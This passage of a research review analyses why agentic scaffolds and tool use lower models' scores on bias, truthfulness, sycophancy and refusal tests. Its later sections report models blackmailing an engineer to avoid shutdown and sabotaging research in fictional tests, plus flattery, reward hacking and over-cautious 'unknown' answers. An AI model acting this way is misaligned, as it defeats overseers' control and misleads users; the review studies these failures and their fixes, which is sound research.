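The intervals are wide because recovery is one small difference divided by another. GPT-5.2 lost 30 answers, so each answer it regains raises its recovery by more than 3 points. Llama 4 lost only 15. The 95 percent interval for the effect of its repair runs from 12 answers lost to 12 gained, which would put its recovery anywhere between about −80 and +80 percent. Its measured recovery of zero is therefore poor evidence that restoring the options doesn't help Llama 4. Gringras also ran the repaired version separately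 from the other two, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the differences.

The missing 40 percent is not a reliable measure of lost alignment, because the repair changed more than one thing and left other damage in place. Each worker got a list of options and an instruction to consider it, and the instruction could have helped or hurt by itself. In the item about the smoke alarm, one worker has to say whether an elderly woman or a teenage boy is more likely to forget a pan. With the options restored, that worker can answer "not enough information". But it still doesn't have the story about the kitchen and is still answering a question about old people in general, so a bad answer may be due to the question it received.

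The repair covers only two of the four tests, so it cannot show how much of the 7.3-point average loss in the main study came from the format. For this reason, Gringras gives no corrected number needed to harm.

### Longer reasoning and more calls

Map-reduce also makes a model write much more before it answers, and the extra text may cause wrong answers. To test this, Gringras took the ordinary direct prompt and added a request to reason before answering, keeping the options, system prompt and answer format the same. He used 200 items: 100 from TruthfulQA, 50 from BBQ and 50 of the factual questions about AI.

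The extra reasoning changed scores by −0.4 points (DeepSeek) to +5.5 points (Gemini). On the same items, map-reduce lowered the five models' scores by 5.5 to 30.0 points. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the reasoning scores leave out unreadable answers and the map-reduce losses come from a separate run with its own baseline. But those differences are unlikely to explain why DeepSeek lost 0.4 points with extra reasoning and 30.0 with map-reduce.

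The control contains no harmful requests, so it can't rule out an effect on refusals. Gringras cites *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which found that longer reasoning reduced safety across the 13 models it tested.

The number of calls is another possible cause. In a larger experiment, all six models answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA items directly and through three four-call chains that differed only in their instructions. The chain with the mildest instructions changed BBQ scores by at most 3.4 points, so sending a question through four calls seems to do little damage on that test.

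On TruthfulQA, the same mild chain raised Llama 4's score by 10.3 points but lowered GPT-5.2's and Mistral's by about 4. Gringras concludes that chain length doesn't drive the effect, which is fair for BBQ but too strong for TruthfulQA.

More calls might also give a model more chances to abandon a right answer. Consistent with this, models tended to lose more under map-reduce on tests where their direct scores were higher (a correlation of −0.41 across 23 combinations of model and test, p = 0.0495). But a higher score also leaves more room for a drop. And because the loss is calculated from the direct score, a lucky direct run would raise both the starting score and the apparent loss, even if the scaffold had no effect.

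### What the reviewer looks for

The other two chains included instructions for progressively stricter checks, for bias on BBQ and for common misconceptions on TruthfulQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and omits the intermediate chain.

| Model | BBQ, direct | BBQ, mild chain | BBQ, strict bias check | TruthfulQA, direct | TruthfulQA, mild chain | TruthfulQA, strict misconception check |
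|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 79.7 | 90.7 | 86.3 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 91.7 |
| Llama 4 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 87.7 | 69.0 | 79.3 | 87.7 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 66.7 | 83.7 | 79.7 | 90.0 |

Compared with a direct call, the strict bias check lowered every model's BBQ score, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, and the strict misconception check raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. The mild chain is a cleaner baseline than a direct call because it makes four calls, as the strict chains do. Compared with the mild chain, the bias check lowered scores by 1.0 to 22.6 points and the misconception check raised them by 1.0 to 12.0. More than half of Llama 4's 18.7-point gain also appeared with the mild chain.

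Most of the drop in bias-test scores under the strict check came from items where the passage settles the question. Suppose the passage states that the old man in the book club forgot the title. The correct answer is the old man, but that answer also matches a stereotype, and a model that has just been strictly instructed to find bias may answer "unknown" instead. On such items, the share of "unknown" answers across the six models rose from 9.4 percent with a direct call to 31.6 percent with the strict check. Mistral's accuracy on them fell by 44.0 points, DeepSeek's by 28.0 and GPT-5.2's by 26.7.

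The critic in the main study had the same effect. It raised accuracy from 96.8 to 98.6 percent on BBQ items where the passage leaves the answer open, but cut it from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on items where the passage gives the answer. BBQ has equal numbers of each, so the net change is (1.8 − 17.0) / 2 = −7.6 points, which is the critic's entire loss on BBQ. The model had the answer options throughout, so there was no format problem to repair.

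This is better described as a loss of usefulness than a loss of safety, much like over-refusal. If the property company's log shows which of two tenants reported a leak late and the assistant says it can't tell, neither tenant has suffered from prejudice. A tester who reads only the BBQ total will see a 7.6-point drop and may think the critic made the model more biased.

A further model call may undo some of the damage. In a small trial with CrewAI, a toolkit for building systems of several agents, Gringras added an adjudicator after the bias checker. The adjudicator reversed 26 of the checker's 29 wrong corrections and introduced no new errors. Across 150 questions, the system with the adjudicator answered 88.7 percent correctly, against 80.7 percent for a two-agent system. That is a difference of only 12 answers, so the 26 reversals don't correspond directly to gains over the two-agent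 system, and Gringras doesn't say that they caused the difference.

In the experiment with the chains, Gringras reused items from the main study and didn't run the statistical tests he had registered, so he presents the results as descriptive. He also can't tell whether mentioning bias in a prompt matters, or only demanding a stricter decision. A third version with an equally strict check for something irrelevant, such as spelling, would help separate the two.

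### What the workers never received

A worker with the right options may still lack the rest of the question. The best evidence comes from a trial with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ items. Gringras's own map-reduce lost 28 points, or 14 answers. A version built with the LangChain toolkit, whose workers also received the original question, lost 4 points, or two answers. The sample is small, but a gap of 12 answers on the same 50 items would be surprising if it were due to chance. The missing question is the most likely cause, but this isn't proven because the two versions also use different prompts.

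This fits the matched experiment on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, where a scaffold that sent the full question to every call did about as well as the direct call.

LangChain isn't a safe choice in itself, though. A different LangChain scaffold, which checks for bias in successive calls, scored 24 points lower than a direct prompt. In a similar trial, a scaffold that uses OpenAI's Agents SDK to hand the question from one agent to another lost 6 points, or three answers. A developer could have predicted very little about these results from the name of the toolkit.

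The natural next experiment would keep one set of map-reduce prompts and vary only whether the workers get the sub-question alone, the sub-question with the options, or the sub-question with the entire original item. The first two versions already exist, and the third would show how much of the remaining 40 percent comes from the workers not seeing the story.

Map-reduce doesn't seem to have lost the standing instructions in the system prompt. Gringras looked for key words from them and found them in all 423 worker inputs and all 150 inputs to the merging call. Only the splitting call, which has a prompt of its own, went without. (Finding the words doesn't show that the model followed the instructions.)

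Another delegating scaffold, the Recursive Language Model, had the opposite fault in an early pilot. It kept the answer options in 78 to 88 percent of its sub-calls but passed the system prompt to none of them. The pilot had too few answers to measure the effect of this omission. A company that puts its safety rules in the system prompt should still check that every call receives them, since restoring the answer options wouldn't restore the rules.

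### Opinions in the sub-questions

Gringras didn't test the repair on the sycophancy items, where missing options aren't the main suspected cause. Models flattered the user more often when the sub-questions repeated the user's opinions. A more careful comparison matches each map-reduce answer with the same model's direct answer to the same item. Map-reduce increased flattery by 6.2 points in the 945 cases where the sub-questions repeated an opinion and reduced it by 4.3 points in the 1,528 cases where they didn't. These effects nearly cancel out, so the average effect is close to zero.

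Under map-reduce, models flattered the user 74.6 percent of the time when the splitting call passed on an opinion and 60.3 percent when it didn't. This is only a correlation, because Gringras sorted the items by what the splitting call had done with them. Some of the difference existed before any splitting, since the changes from direct answering imply that the models' direct answers to the same two groups of items were flattering about 68 and 65 percent of the time. So roughly 4 of the 14 points reflect items or models that were more prone to flattery anyway, and at most the other 10 could be an effect of the repeated opinions.

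The models also differ a lot. When an opinion reached the workers, the rate of non-flattering answers was 27 points lower for Opus and 23 points lower for Llama 4, but only 5 to 8 points lower for the other three. DeepSeek passed on opinions more often than Opus but lost only 4.2 points under map-reduce, a quarter of Opus's loss. If repeated opinions do cause flattery, they matter much more for some models than for others. A simple way to test whether they cause it would be to delete the opinions from a random half of the sub-questions before the workers receive them.

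### Losses with nothing to put back

None of these repairs helps with the fraudulent bank email. The models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested with tools received the user's full request and still refused less often, so there was nothing missing from it to restore. The company also can't go back to the original format, because sending email is the point of the product.

Describing the tools in plain text, perhaps the closest thing to repairing the format, restores much of the harm signal inside some models. But when Gupta and colleagues restored that signal directly, four of five models still made most of their unsafe tool calls. Many unsafe calls also remain when the system prompt includes safety reminders.

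So the cause may lie in how the models learned to refuse. One hypothesis is that developers teach refusal mainly with example conversations, in which the model learns to reply "I can't help with that" to a message. This training would only partly carry over to cases where refusing means not making a tool call.

Gringras links his results to *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). By his account, the paper found that standard safety training didn't prevent misbehaviour when models moved from chat to agentic tasks, and that tests with chat-like prompts missed the problem. That misbehaviour grew out of reward hacking, which means earning reward in training by cheating. A normal model may have a different problem when it sends an email it would have declined to write in chat.

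### What Anthropic changed in Claude's training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes how Anthropic dealt with a serious failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, a model working alone with tools faced an ethical dilemma and sometimes did something terrible, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all the training environments meant to make Claude harmless were chats without tool calls.

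Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, or Claude might have picked it up from other parts of its training. They favour the third, that the safety training didn't cover such situations, so Claude fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including stories about rogue AIs.

One experiment added tool definitions to the existing chat environments and varied the system prompts more. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were useless for answering them. Training in these environments still reduced the misbehaviour substantially. This fits the chat-training hypothesis well and parallels Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that merely making tools visible can lower refusals. But the system prompts also changed, so the tools may not account for all of the reduction.

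Another experiment counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. The training data consisted only of chats in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. It contained no tools, and Claude had no decision of its own to make. Training on three million tokens of this data cut the misbehaviour to about 1 percent.

Training on examples that closely resembled the test worked less well at first. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faces a similar dilemma and behaves well, the rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. Reaching about 1 percent took roughly 85 million tokens of such transcripts, 28 times the size of the advice data.

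The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. In the full method, Claude rewrites each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

Advice given in chat solved the problem, so a lack of tools in the training data can't be the whole cause. This better fits the more modest hypothesis that safety training in chat can carry over to tools, but that plain examples of good behaviour don't reliably achieve this. The fine-tuning experiment by Nawal and colleagues is consistent with that hypothesis, since training on chat refusals carried over cleanly to the search decision in only three of seven models.

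This evidence differs from the property company's problem because Claude came up with the blackmail itself, while the employee asks for the fraudulent email outright. A training method that fixes one may not fix the other. Progress was uneven even within Anthropic's tests, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on dilemmas like those in the test, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. In a follow-up, Anthropic searched other simulated deployments and found further cases of harmful behaviour in frontier models.

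In a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the other names detach the model from the character its safety training shaped. They haven't shown that renaming an assistant makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, but any company that gives its assistant a name could easily test this before release.

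### Training on tool use directly

Developers can also put harmful tool requests into the training data. *AgentAlign* (2025) trained models from three families on refusals of harmful agentic requests and examples of harmless tasks that take several tool calls. Afterwards, the three models refused 79.5, 85.8 and 88.6 percent of harmful requests, and between 2.8 and 12.5 percent of harmless ones.

Prompting the models to refuse harmful requests had much less effect, raising Qwen's refusal rate from 21.6 to 44.3 percent and Ministral's from 0.0 to 0.6 percent. A reminder apparently helps little unless the model already has some tendency to refuse.

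*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several related methods. One trains an agent in a simulated environment to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. Another gives complete runs separate scores for tool choice, tool inputs, the written reply and helpfulness. This seems well suited to evaluating a model that makes a tool call and then refuses in its reply, because the call is scored separately from the refusal.

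These results suggest that training can reduce the loss, but they don't show what caused it. A treatment can work even when its absence didn't cause the problem, as when aspirin relieves a headache. *AgentAlign* would support the chat-training hypothesis much better if it had also trained the same models on an equal number of chat refusals and found that this reduced the loss less.

Nawal and colleagues recommend almost exactly this experiment. It would start with one model and make three copies. The first would train on written refusals, the second on decisions about whether to call a tool, and the third on a mixture, with the same amount of training for each. The tester would then send every copy the same harmful and harmless requests, with and without tools. For the harmful requests with tools, the key comparison is:

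advantage of tool training = refusal rate after tool training − refusal rate after chat training

The chat-training hypothesis predicts a clear advantage on harmful requests and little or none on harmless ones. An advantage near zero would suggest that the model needed more or better safety training of any kind. If refusals of harmless requests rose as much as refusals of harmful ones, the model would only have learned to avoid tools, as Granite did after Nawal and colleagues trained it. No published experiment seems to include all three copies.

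Even that wouldn't show when the problem first arises. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training, training in tool use, or some interaction between them could be responsible. For example, safety training may cover tools well enough, but later training to complete tasks may weaken its effect. A developer that has saved a copy of its model after each stage could run the same requests on every copy to see when the gap appears.

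*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that looking for better refusal training is a mistake. On this view, an agent does harm when it uses more authority than the user granted, and the text the model reads doesn't contain information about how much authority that was. Training therefore can't teach the right behaviour, and software outside the model has to limit what the agent may do.

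This is persuasive for some requests. If an employee tells the assistant to refund a deposit, the wording doesn't show whether that employee has permission to approve refunds, and refusal training can't change that. But the harm in the bank email is plain from the request, and many models refuse it in chat. Permission limits might not stop it, because the employee may well have the right to email tenants. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* also reports that safety training can make multi-step agents fail before any threat appears, but *AgentAlign* found no such loss on harmless tasks. The company would be wise to use both a software limit on refunds and a model that won't impersonate a bank.

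The table sets out the evidence for each proposed cause.

| Possible cause | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answer options | Restoring them brought back 60 percent of the map-reduce loss on BBQ and TruthfulQA, and between 0 and 91 percent in single models | The repair added an instruction as well as the options |
| Longer reasoning | Reasoning in a single call changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points | Whether longer reasoning affects refusals |
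| More calls | A mild four-call chain changed BBQ scores by at most 3.4 points | Why the same chain raised Llama 4's TruthfulQA score by 10.3 points |
| Review instructions | Strict bias checks lowered BBQ by 2.3 to 22.0 points; strict misconception checks raised TruthfulQA by 0.4 to 18.7 | Whether the subject of the check matters or only its strictness |
| Missing context | A map-reduce whose workers had the question lost 4 points, against 28 without it | The prompts also differed, and the trial used one model and 50 items |
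| User's opinions in sub-questions | Flattery rose by 6.2 points where opinions got through and fell by 4.3 where they didn't | Whether the opinions cause the flattery |
| Safety training mostly in chat | Adding unused tools to Claude's safety training reduced harmful actions; training on harmful tool requests raised refusals | Chat-only advice worked too, and nobody has compared equal amounts of chat and tool training |
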